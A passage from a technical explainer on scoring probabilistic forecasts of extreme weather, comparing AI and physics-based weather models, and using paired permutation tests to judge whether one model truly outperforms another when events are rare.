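The outcomes can also influence the comparison through the thresholds. Suppose we set each city's threshold at the 95th percentile of the test summers. Each city then exceeds its threshold on 5% of test days. A model that always forecasts a 5% chance of exceedance for each city will have the right frequency, even if the test summers were exceptionally hot and the model did not predict the heat. With thresholds from the training data, exceedances might rise to 8% of days in those summers, and the score would reward a model that predicted the rise.

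Setting the thresholds from the training data also fixes the forecast event before the outcomes are known. An analyst who saw the outcomes first could place the threshold just below a famous heatwave, or try several thresholds and keep the one that favours a preferred model.

Loveday and Hertneky tested rainfall forecasts at US weather stations, many of which lacked long records, so they took each station's 99th percentile for 1990–2020 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. These thresholds differ from those the stations' own records would give, so the events may be somewhat more or less common than the percentile suggests. But the thresholds do not depend on the test outcomes, so scoring with them does not reward exaggerated forecasts.

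### Putting the weight on the threshold

Someone who cares mainly about extremes can weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes. Let f_t be the forecast probability that the temperature exceeds t, and let y_t equal 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The threshold-weighted score adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds:

$$\int w(t)\,(f_t-y_t)^2\,dt$$

If the weight w(t) is 1 everywhere, this score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for forecasts of a whole distribution. Setting w(t) to 0 below a high threshold and 1 above it concentrates the score on extremes. The score remains proper because the weights do not depend on the outcome and every day is still scored.

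For example, suppose a model gives Paris probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 of exceeding 34, 36 and 38°C, and we weight the three thresholds equally. If the temperature reaches 35°C, the Brier scores are 0.49, 0.01 and 0.0004, which add up to about 0.50. If it reaches only 25°C, they are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.0004, which add up to about 0.10. A model that exaggerated the chance of extreme heat would do better on the first day but worse on the second.

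Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulated forecasters. When they scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had a better ordinary CRPS than the perfect forecaster, 0.79 against 0.96. When they used all cases and put the weight on thresholds above the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. However, the forecaster who knew only the long-run average scored 0.019, almost as well as the perfect one.

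For Paris and Berlin, we can raise both thresholds together, from each city's 95th percentile to its 99th and beyond, and take a weighted sum of the Brier scores for the joint exceedance at each level. The Brier score for a single pair of thresholds is the special case with all the weight on one level. It already concentrates on extremes, so we don't need to drop the quiet days. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) extends weighted scores to several variables more generally, because several moderate events can combine to cause great harm.

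Researchers disagree about how much the weighting helps. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that it did not consistently help tests identify the better forecast. If no observation passes the threshold, the model that gives extremes the lower probability scores better, even if it is wrong. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting had little chance to help in these simulations because the competing forecasts were all correct in the lower tail. In their view, weighting is useful when a model is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere, since an unweighted score would penalize it for errors that do not matter to the user.

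Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, raise a more basic objection by proving that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can still have an expected weighted score as close as we like to that of the true distribution. A good score above the 95th percentile is therefore weak evidence about events far beyond the record.

### AI weather models and record heat

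Recent evaluations of AI weather models show how much the selection of cases can matter. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European weather centre ECMWF. They used forecasts for 2022 and counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place and month. Each model gave a single temperature instead of a probability. Pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, the results for heat records were:

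| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally came first, as it had in an earlier study that selected cases in the same way. That selection excludes false alarms, which were HRES's main weakness. When they scored all cases with a threshold-weighted squared error, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. But this score penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which favours models that rarely forecast records. After recalibration, neither HRES nor the AI models were consistently better,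 and the researchers concluded that all the models contained roughly similar information about extremes.

Loveday and Hertneky scored all cases in 32 months of US rainfall forecasts from GraphCast and HRRR, a physics-based model with a much finer grid. When they compared the models over areas of equal size, HRRR had the better ordinary CRPS at every lead time. When they weighted only rainfall above the 99th percentile, HRRR was better at short lead times but not at longer ones. Both scores are proper, so neither rewards exaggeration, and the ranking changed because they measure different aspects of the forecasts.

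Probability forecasts avoid the trade-off between misses and false alarms that comes with forecasting a single temperature. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds from 1979–2017 data and calculated Brier scores over all land cases in 2022, whether or not a heat record occurred. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, improved on the ECMWF ensemble's Brier score for records by 24%, and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, improved on it by 21%. These scores are for one place at a time, so they do not show which model best forecasts records in two places together.

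The outcome indicator also depends on the source of the observations. Wessel and colleagues took their outcomes from ECMWF's operational analyses, which contained 795,818 record cases in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases were records in both. When they used ERA5, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again scored better, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's improvement three days ahead was 10%.

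## The permutation test step by step

If random swaps of the two models' labels often produce a lead as large as the real one, the lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Why the scores stay in pairs

Both models are scored on the same easy and hard days. Almost every forecast of a joint exceedance is low, so almost every model scores badly on a day with one and well on a day without one. This shared variation makes the average scores uncertain but doesn't show which model is better. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each day removes it.

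The gain in precision can be enormous. Suppose again that A always forecasts 0.0025 and B always forecasts 0.02, and that nine of the 460 test days are joint exceedances. B then leads by 0.00029. If we treated the models' scores as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.0089, thirty times the lead itself. The standard error calculated from the paired differences is about 0.00023, or forty times smaller. For independent days, the variance of the lead is

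$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the models' daily scores and ρ is the correlation between them. Treating the samples as unrelated amounts to setting ρ to 0. In this example ρ is 1, because each model has one score on all event days and another on all quiet days.

A test that shuffles all the scores freely loses this advantage. It pools the 920 scores and divides them at random into two groups of 460. One group may receive ten of the eighteen event-day scores and the other eight, which shifts the difference between the averages by about 0.004, fifteen times B's lead. Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, rejects free shuffling for economic forecasts because each forecast refers to a particular year. He compares the forecasters to two medical treatments because they start from the same raw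 data but "treat" them with different models, so it is fair to compare them within each year.

### The algorithm

1. Calculate the paired score difference d for every test case, and the observed mean D.
2. For each case, toss a fair coin (on a computer) and reverse the sign of d if it lands heads.
3. Calculate the mean of the resulting values, D*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a large number of times, m.
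5. Count the repetitions in which D* is at least as large as D. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

In symbols, each repetition calculates

$$D^*=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,d_i$$

where each sign s_i is +1 or −1 with probability one half. Reversing the sign of d has the same effect as swapping the two models' scores, because d is A's score minus B's. Neither model has to run again, so even thousands of repetitions are quick.

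Some measures of forecast quality, such as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, are not averages of daily scores, so there is no d to reverse. Instead, we can swap the two models' forecasts for the same time and recalculate the measure after each set of swaps. *Using Deep Learning to Identify Initial Error Sensitivity for Interpretable ENSO Forecasts* (2024) does this for two methods of forecasting El Niño. With three forecasts from each method, x₁, x₂, x₃ and y₁, y₂, y₃, one possible set of swaps gives the series y₁, x₂, y₃ and x₁, y₂, x₃.

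### All 64 sign patterns of the six-day example

With six test cases, we can list all 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns instead of tossing coins. The differences in the six-day example were 0.39, −0.03, −0.05, 0.33, −0.08 and 0.20, which add up to 0.76. Every pattern has the same number of days, so we can compare sums instead of means.

If all six differences were positive, the sum would be 1.08. Making one of them negative lowers the sum by twice its size. A negative sign on day 6 would therefore reduce the sum to at most 0.68, and a negative sign on day 1 or day 4 would reduce it further. The sum can reach 0.76 only if days 1, 4 and 6 are all positive, while the other three days can take either sign. That leaves eight patterns:

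| Day 2 (0.03) | Day 3 (0.05) | Day 5 (0.08) | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 1.08 | 0.180 |
| − | + | + | 1.02 | 0.170 |
| + | − | + | 0.98 | 0.163 |
| − | − | + | 0.92 | 0.153 |
| + | + | − | 0.92 | 0.153 |
| − | + | − | 0.86 | 0.143 |
| + | − | − | 0.82 | 0.137 |
| − | − | − (observed) | 0.76 | 0.127 |

The p-value is 8/64 = 0.125, so random labels give B a lead at least this large one time in eight, even though B's average score is about half of A's. B's lead depends entirely on the three event days, and the probability that random labels give B the better score on all three is (1/2)³ = 1/8.

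Shuffling the scores freely would have given a different p-value, 0.155. There are 924 ways to divide the twelve scores into two groups of six, and 143 of them give B a lead at least as large as the observed one.

The number of cases also limits how small the p-value can be. If B had scored better on all six days, only the observed pattern would reach the observed sum, and the p-value would be 1/64, or about 0.016. With four cases, the p-value can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625, so no result would pass the 5% threshold. *Forecast evaluation II* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) presents simulations with 1 to 15 observations, in which the most sensitive score needed six or seven observations to detect a wrong model at the 5% level, close to the permutation test's minimum of five.

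### Why the p-value is valid

The null hypothesis, called exchangeability, is that swapping the two models' scores within any case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If it is true, a difference of +0.39 on day 1 was as likely as one of −0.39. Flipping the signs on any combination of days also leaves the probability unchanged, so given the sizes of the six differences, all 64 sign patterns were equally likely. The probability that the observed pattern would be among the eight with the largest sums was therefore 8/64.

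The same argument works for any number of cases. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most α, so rejecting it whenever p is at most 0.05 gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the differences are few or not normally distributed. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) prove this in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* for comparisons of forecasting models on any number of datasets, which may differ in size. In their version, one coin toss reverses all the differences from a dataset together.

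In an experiment, random assignment can guarantee exchangeability. If a coin toss decides which of two plants gets a fertilizer, and the fertilizer has no effect, the labels are arbitrary. Forecasts aren't randomly assigned to models, so a forecaster has to assume exchangeability. Equal expected scores don't guarantee it, and dependence between neighbouring days can break it. In Sikder and Pillutla's simulations of models with no true difference, a test with random signs had false alarm rates of 4.6% to 5.4% in five settings without lopsided differences between datasets, and 5.9% and 7.0% in two settings with strongly lopsided differences.

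Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that the proof requires the set of sign patterns to form a group, which means that applying one pattern in the set after another always gives a pattern in the set. All 64 patterns form a group, but the 20 patterns that reverse exactly three of the six days do not, because reversing the same three days twice reverses none. An analyst might still choose these 20 because they mix the labels evenly. Only one of them reaches the observed sum in the six-day example, so the p-value would appear to be 0.05 instead of 0.125. Hemerik and Goeman warn that several published studies used such "balanced permutations", which produce too many false alarms.

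When there are few cases, the test is conservative. At the 5% level, we can reject the null hypothesis only if the observed sum is among the three largest of the 64, since 3/64 is 4.7% and 4/64 is 6.3%. Hemerik and Goeman describe how to use the remaining 0.3% by rejecting at random in borderline cases. In the six-day example, a sum of 0.92 would be borderline, and we would reject with a probability of 0.1. They point out that this makes the result less reproducible, because it may depend on a random decision.

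### Random draws and the "+1"

The number of sign patterns doubles with every case. Sikder and Pillutla listed all 2²⁸ patterns, about 268 million, to compare AI models on the 28 datasets of GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard for time-series forecasting. With 40 cases there are about a trillion patterns, and with 460 there are about 3 × 10¹³⁸, so the test must use a random sample.

A small random sample from the full list is usually enough. When Sikder and Pillutla replaced the full list with 99,999 random draws, every p-value stayed within 0.0035 of the exact one. For the entries in ninth and tenth place, the p-value was 0.040 with the full list and 0.041 with the random draws.

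A p-value estimated from random draws should never be zero, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. A p-value of zero would mean that the observed lead was impossible under the null hypothesis, but the real labels are themselves one of the equally likely patterns, so the full list always gives a p-value above zero. The share of draws that reach the observed mean, b/m, is therefore the wrong estimate, because it is zero when no draw reaches that mean.

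The correct formula follows from counting the real labels along with the draws. Together they give m + 1 means. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the observed mean is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the probability that at most b draws exceed it is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Without the correction, the test gives too many false alarms. Phipson and Smyth show that rejecting when b/m is at most α gives a false alarm with probability (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. At the 5% level, that probability is 9.5% with 20 draws and 5.01% with 10,000.

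The correction therefore hardly matters for a single comparison with 10,000 draws, but it matters a great deal when there are many comparisons. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each. Without the correction, about 30 genes will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has an effect. No adjustment for multiple tests can remove them, because zero is below every threshold. The same problem could occur when comparing two weather models at every point on a global map.

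The formula slightly overstates the p-value when draws can repeat, because some of them may reproduce the real labels. Phipson and Smyth calculate the size of this effect for an experiment with two groups of five, which has 252 possible arrangements. If none of 100 draws is as extreme as the data, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. With 460 test cases, the chance of a repeat is negligible.

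Hemerik and Goeman consider Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete because it treats the draws as new datasets generated under the null hypothesis. The draws are rearrangements of the same data, so they depend on one another. Hemerik and Goeman give a proof based on the group property, which leaves the formula unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that the test would not be valid without the "+1".

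The p-value from random draws also has a sampling error, with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/m). With 10,000 draws, this is 0.0033 for the six-day example's p-value of 0.125, 0.0022 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.0010 for a p-value of 0.01. If the full list would give 0.05, about half of all runs will fall below that value and half above it, so two analysts with the same data may reach different conclusions. They can resolve the disagreement with a million draws, which reduce the standard error to 0.0002. More draws make the p-value more precise but cannot make up for a shortage of test cases.

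### One-sided and two-sided tests

The p-value of 0.125 is one-sided because it counts only patterns that favour B, so it applies to the question of whether B is better than A. To test whether the models differ in either direction, we use a two-sided test, which counts every pattern whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Reversing all six signs in a pattern turns a lead for B into an equal lead for A, so the two-sided p-value is exactly twice as large, at 16/64 = 0.25.

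A one-sided test is reasonable if we choose its direction before seeing the scores and then keep to it. For example, Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether modelling the dependence between places improves forecasts of joint exceedances, so they tested only for an improvement. If we had set out to show that A was better, the p-value in the six-day example would be 57/64, or 0.89, and we could not switch to 0.125 after seeing that B leads. An analyst who always tests in favour of whichever model is ahead will reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time at a nominal level of 5%.

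Döhrn's comparison of eight forecasters of US economic growth shows how much the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can matter. Over 2008–2018, the Eaton Corporation's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.35, against 0.60 for the bank Wells Fargo. About 95% of label swaps gave Eaton a smaller advantage than the one observed, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.05 and the two-sided p-value about 0.10. Döhrn had no prior reason to expect Eaton to win, and he used the two-sided test.

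Analysts should also choose the score in advance, because different scores can give different p-values for the same forecasts. When Döhrn used absolute errors instead of squared ones, the one-sided p-value for Eaton against Wells Fargo fell to about 0.03. He recommends absolute errors because tests using them detected differences more often in his simulations. This advice does not apply to probability forecasts of rare events, because forecasts that are too low score better on absolute error than accurate ones.

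### Zero differences and lost ties

If both models give the same forecast, d is zero and reversing its sign changes nothing. This is common with simulated forecasts of rare events, since both models may produce no joint exceedances in any of their simulations. Such days lower the average lead but don't change the p-value. If we added 454 days with d = 0 to the six-day example, B's average lead would shrink from 0.127 to 0.0017, but the p-value would still be 0.125. We can leave these days out to make the list of patterns much shorter, but we should include them when reporting the average scores.

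The p-value calculation must count every pattern whose mean equals or exceeds the observed mean. A computer can miss ties because it stores most decimal fractions only approximately. Two sums that should be equal may then differ around the sixteenth decimal place, depending on the order of the arithmetic.

The error can be large when forecasts repeat. Suppose A forecasts 0.4 and B forecasts 0.6 on each of six days, and the event happens on five of them. B gains 0.20 on each event day and loses 0.20 on the other day, so the observed sum is 0.80. One pattern gives a larger sum, and six patterns, including the observed one, give exactly 0.80. The correct p-value is 7/64, or 0.11. If rounding pushed all six tied sums just below the observed value, the p-value would drop to 1/64, or 0.016, and an unremarkable lead would look significant. To prevent this, we can count every mean that is no more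 than a tiny amount, such as 10⁻¹², below the observed one. We can also work in whole numbers, in this example by multiplying the scores by 100 and rounding them.

### From maize to weather forecasts

The British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the paired permutation test in 1935 in his book *The Design of Experiments*, in the chapter *A Historical Experiment on Growth Rate*. *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data* (Jacquez and Jacquez, 2002) recounts his example, Charles Darwin's comparison of cross-fertilized and self-fertilized plants. Darwin grew fifteen pairs of maize seedlings, with both plants in a pair the same age and under the same conditions. If the type of fertilization made no difference, the two heights in each pair could be swapped, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. In 1937 the Australian statistician Edwin Pitman developed permutation tests for samples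 from populations of any form.

Fisher's method required listing every pattern, which was laborious without a computer. According to Phipson and Smyth, Meyer Dwass first proposed using a random subset in 1957, and George Barnard suggested the related idea of testing against simulated data in 1963. Both gave formulas for the exact p-value, but later authors largely forgot them, and many textbooks recommended the faulty estimate b/m instead.

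Meteorologists adopted such tests early because they often have few cases. Döhrn cites work by Preisendorfer and Barnett from 1983. In 1999 Thomas Hamill described a version for precipitation forecasts, which the forecast-verification software MATS still applies to tables that count hits, misses and false alarms. According to its *contingency table statistical significance* page, MATS makes 1,000 random swaps of the two models' tables for the same forecast time, and gives no standard error if there are too few times to compare. Researchers have since applied permutation tests to many kinds of proper scores. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021), for example, uses them for forecasts of where points will fall on a map.

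An alternative is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe as the most commonly applied test of equal forecast performance. It divides the mean score difference by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, which is a large-sample approximation. In Döhrn's simulations with 8 to 14 pairs of forecast errors, the permutation tests detected a true difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test in every setting. But he drew the errors from a normal distribution and made one forecaster worse by adding a constant to its errors. Brier score differences for rare events have many tiny values and a few large ones, so his ranking of the tests may not hold for joint exceedances.

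### Software

The R package surveillance, which epidemiologists use to model outbreaks, includes a function for this test called permutationTest. Michaela Paul wrote it in 2011–2012, and Sebastian Meyer later extended it. The user supplies two lists of scores, one per model, with the cases in the same order. Their help page, *Monte Carlo Permutation Test for Paired Individual Scores*, gives a default of 9,999 draws, which makes the denominator of the p-value 10,000. According to the page, the result depends on the seed of the random number generator, so analysts need to report the seed for others to reproduce the exact p-value.

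The function offers only a two-sided test. For a one-sided test, we can halve its p-value if the lead is in the direction we chose in advance. If the other model leads, the one-sided p-value is roughly 1 minus half the two-sided p-value.

Paul and Meyer's source code, *R/permutationTest.R*, includes the "+1" in both the numerator and the denominator. It also counts ties, although the help page mentions only differences "larger than" the observed one. But the code calculates the observed and permuted differences in slightly different ways and compares them without any tolerance, so rounding can make it miss some ties. For the six-day example, it should return a p-value of about 0.25, but this would fall to about 0.22 if it missed the two patterns that tie with the observed lead in size.

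The function also reports the p-value of a paired t-test, which is 0.19 for the six days. This test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. Another R package, scoringutils, has a version modelled on the one in surveillance. According to R Documentation's *permutation_test* page, it adds a one-sided option but makes only 999 draws by default. With that many draws, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007, so a borderline result needs more draws.

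## What a small p-value does and does not show

"Neither model is better" can mean that the two models' scores are exchangeable, so that a score difference of +0.05 is exactly as likely as one of −0.05. Most people who compare forecasts mean something weaker, that the two models have the same expected score. Exchangeable scores have equal expectations, but two models with equal expected scores can have score differences that are far from symmetric about zero. The permutation test controls the false alarm rate exactly under exchangeability, but only approximately, or not at all, if just the expected scores are equal.

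*Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016) draws a parallel with an older distinction in the analysis of experiments. Ronald Fisher's "sharp" null hypothesis is that a treatment has no effect on any individual, while Jerzy Neyman's "weak" null hypothesis is that its average effect is zero.

### Twenty cases without an event

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.06 in every case, model A always forecasts 0.02 and model B always forecasts 0.10. Both forecasts miss the true probability by 0.04, so the two models have the same expected Brier score. The paired score difference d can take only two values. Without an event it is 0.02² − 0.10² = −0.0096, which favours A, and with an event it is 0.98² − 0.90² = +0.1504, which favours B. The expected difference is zero:

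$$0.94\times(-0.0096)+0.06\times 0.1504=0$$

The probability of no event in 20 independent cases is 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29. If no event occurs, A scores better in every case, and only one of the roughly one million sign patterns gives A a lead as large as the observed one. The one-sided p-value is then about 0.000001, the smallest possible with 20 cases. At the 5% level, we would therefore conclude that A is better about 29% of the time, even though the models are equally good. A two-sided test has the same problem because it only doubles the p-value.

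If one of the 20 cases had been an event, A would still lead by 0.0016 per case, but the p-value would be 0.50. Twenty cases without an event are quite weak evidence for A. If one of the two models had the true probability, 20 such cases would be 5.5 times as likely under A's 0.02 as under B's 0.10, which favours A but is far short of a million to one.

Almost all the false alarms favour the model with the lower forecasts. If we test instead whether B is better, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when there are at least five events, which happens in about 0.6% of samples. In this example, a small p-value is therefore more trustworthy when it favours the model that gives rare events a higher probability.

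The test correctly rejected exchangeability, which was false. When two models make constant but different forecasts a and b, the difference between their scores takes one value if the event occurs and another if it does not. These two values have the same size only if a + b = 1, and they are equally likely only if the event has a probability of one half. For a rare event, we therefore know before collecting any data that the scores of two such models are not exchangeable, and we learn nothing new by rejecting exchangeability. Exchangeability is more plausible for two runs of the same simulation model with different random numbers, since either run may give the higher probability on a given day.

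### More cases help if they bring more events

In large samples, the test can be approximately valid for equal expected scores. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) explains why this holds when the differences d are independent and have the same distribution, with finite variance. Randomly flipping their signs produces means that centre on zero, with a variance equal to the average of d² divided by n. If the expected difference is zero, the observed mean has nearly the same variance when n is large. Both distributions approach the same normal curve as n grows, so the false alarm rate approaches the nominal level even if the differences are lopsided.

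How fast this happens depends on the events. *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) derives the large-sample result from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits the distance between the distribution of a mean and the normal curve. The limit is proportional to the average of |d|³ divided by σ³√n, where σ is the standard deviation of d. For two constant forecasts with equal expected scores, this ratio is

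$$\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

For a rare event, the skewness of the mean is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. Adding cases without events therefore does not bring the mean closer to a normal distribution.

With the same forecasts and the same true probability of 0.06, we can calculate how often a one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly finds A better:

| Independent cases | Expected events | False alarms in favour of A |
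|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 50 | 3 | 19% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 200 | 12 | 8% |
| 460 | 27.6 | 8% |

The rate does not fall smoothly, because events come in whole numbers. With 100 cases, the result significantly favors A if there are two events or fewer. Three events give a p-value of about 0.052, just above the threshold.

For Paris and Berlin, 460 days may be no better than 20 cases in this example. If the joint probability is 0.0025, the 460 days in five summers contain 1.15 joint exceedances on average. If one model always forecasts 0.001 and the other always forecasts 0.004, their expected scores are equal. But even if the days are independent, 32% of test periods contain no joint exceedance. In each of those periods, the lower forecast scores better, and the test gives the smallest possible p-value.

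No fixed number of cases is always enough to keep the false alarm rate near 5%. If the true probability were 0.0001, about 96% of 460-day test periods would contain no event. In those periods, a model that always forecast 0 would appear significantly better than one that always forecast 0.0002, although the two are equally good. Romano (2004), in *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems*, likewise shows that for most nonparametric models the size of the t-test, meaning its highest false alarm rate over all distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis, is 100% at every sample size. For any one distribution, the false alarm rate still approaches 5% as the number of cases grows, but the number needed depends on the distribution.

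### Why studentizing does not help

A common remedy for permutation tests is to studentize the statistic, which means dividing the difference in means by its estimated standard error. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, recommend it for a different design, in which the two samples are independent and the test shuffles all the observations freely. Suppose the samples have sizes m and n and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. In large samples with equal means, the true variance of the difference in means and the variance that shuffling produces are

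$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{m}$$

Shuffling pairs each sample's variance with the other sample's size. If the smaller sample makes up a fifth of the data and has three times the standard deviation of the larger one, a two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 25% of the time, however much data we collect. Chung and Romano warn that such a test can declare the wrong sample better. They prove that studentizing the test statistic restores the correct false alarm rate in large samples and keeps the test exact when the two distributions are identical.

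In a paired comparison, both models have the same number of scores, and studentizing makes no difference to the p-value at all. The paired t-statistic is

$$t=\frac{D}{s/\sqrt n},\qquad s^2=\frac{\sum d_i^2-nD^2}{n-1}$$

where D is the mean difference. Reversing signs changes D but not the sum of the squares, so t rises whenever D rises. Ranking the sign patterns by t therefore gives the same order as ranking them by D, and the same p-value.

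In the 20 cases without an event, all the differences are −0.0096, so their standard deviation s is zero and t is infinite. If B instead forecast 0.08 in half of the cases and 0.12 in the other half, the differences would be −0.006 and −0.014, and t would still be large in magnitude, at about −11. A standard error calculated only from cases without an event measures how much these small differences vary and does not account for the large difference that an event would have produced.

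Studentizing can matter if one model's forecasts are missing on some days, because the analysis then combines paired and unpaired scores. *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) proposes a studentized test for such data. In most of its simulations, the test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the nominal level, but it was too high in small samples with strongly correlated pairs from the exponential distribution, which is skewed.

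### The t-test, the Diebold–Mariano test and the bootstrap

The paired t-test and the Diebold–Mariano test are common alternatives that directly test whether two models have equal expected scores. The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error and compares the result with Student's t-distribution. It is exact if the differences are independent and normally distributed, and otherwise it relies on a large sample. The Diebold–Mariano test is similar, but its standard error can allow for correlation between neighbouring days. Döhrn lists its known weaknesses: it gives too many false alarms in small samples and when errors are heavy-tailed, and it performs poorly when the behaviour of the errors changes over time.

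The bootstrap uses resampling instead of the normal curve. From n observed differences, a computer draws n at random with replacement, calculates their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form an approximate confidence interval for the expected difference. The method relies on the sample being representative of the population. When the sample contains no event, neither does any resample, so the interval is the single value −0.0096. With one event in 20 cases, the interval runs from −0.0096 to +0.0144 and includes zero.

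All three methods therefore share the permutation test's false alarm rate of at least 29% in this example. They also lack the permutation test's general guarantee in small samples when the scores are exchangeable, which is why Chung and Romano prefer permutation to resampling methods such as the bootstrap.

### What Döhrn's simulations establish

Döhrn's simulations with normally distributed errors show how much the permutation test can gain over the Diebold–Mariano test. He ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and added a growing constant to one forecaster's errors until the tests detected the difference 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the tests needed these constants:

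| Test | 8 pairs | 14 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, absolute errors | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Permutation, squared errors | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Diebold–Mariano | 1.40 | 1.10 |

When there was no true difference, the permutation test on squared errors had a false alarm rate of 3.1% to 5.6% across all sample sizes and standard deviations. The Diebold–Mariano test had a rate of at least 6.5% in 15 of the 16 settings, reaching 9.3% in one. It also detected fewer true differences, despite its higher false alarm rate.

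Ritzwoller and colleagues show that when the differences are normally distributed and the sample is large, the permutation test has the same power to detect small shifts as the best available test.

Döhrn's simulations do not settle the case of rare events. He drew the errors of two equally good forecasters from the same distribution, which made their scores exchangeable. His false alarm rates therefore do not show how the test behaves when two models have equal expected scores but skewed score differences. His power results come from data in which every pair carries some information about the gap between the forecasters. With a joint probability of 0.02, about 75% of samples of 14 independent cases would contain no event, and any significant difference found in those samples would be based only on cases without an event.

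### Random signs for every proper score at once

Two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently, so the model with the better Brier score may not be better on another proper score. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (Ehm and Krüger, 2018) extends the sign-flip test to a family of scores. For a yes-or-no event, each score in the family corresponds to a user who takes precautions when the forecast probability is above a level θ. The user's loss is θ if the precautions were unnecessary and 1 − θ if the event occurs without precautions. Every proper score is a weighted average of these losses over θ, and the Brier score weights all levels equally.

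In the example with a true probability of 0.06, a user who takes precautions when the forecast is above 0.05 does so under B's forecast of 0.10 but not under A's forecast of 0.02. This user's expected cost is 0.047 with B and 0.057 with A. For a user with a threshold of 0.08, the expected cost is 0.075 with B and 0.055 with A. The two models have equal Brier scores on average, but which one is better depends on the user's threshold.

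The test calculates the score difference at every level θ and typically uses the largest one as its statistic. It then multiplies each case's differences by a random sign, the same at all levels, and recalculates the statistic. The null hypothesis is that one model is at least as good as the other at every level, on average over the test period and given what was known when the forecasts were made. This hypothesis does not require the differences to be symmetric, but as a result the test is only approximately valid, in large samples. The validity of the one-sided version also depends in general on a mathematical inequality that Ehm and Krüger could not prove, though they found no counterexample in numerical experiments.

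Their large-sample theory assumes that forecasts do not bunch at a few values, but probabilities counted from small ensembles often do. Random signs also do not solve the problem of missing events. If the true probability is 0.10, B is exactly right and at least as good as A for every user. But there is a 12% chance that 20 independent cases contain no event, and the test then rejects the hypothesis that B is at least as good.

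### Using the limits of the score

*A More Robust t-Test* (2020) recalls Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that we cannot learn about a population mean from independent observations alone, however many we have. A test of a mean therefore needs some restriction on the data, such as known limits. Brier score differences always lie between −1 and 1, and the two forecasts usually give much narrower limits.

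When both forecasts are constant, A has the better expected score if the true probability is below their midpoint, here 0.06, and B does if it is above. We can therefore count the events and use an exact binomial test. If the true probability is 0.06, the chance of no event in 20 cases is 0.29, so the one-sided p-value is 0.29 instead of 0.000001.

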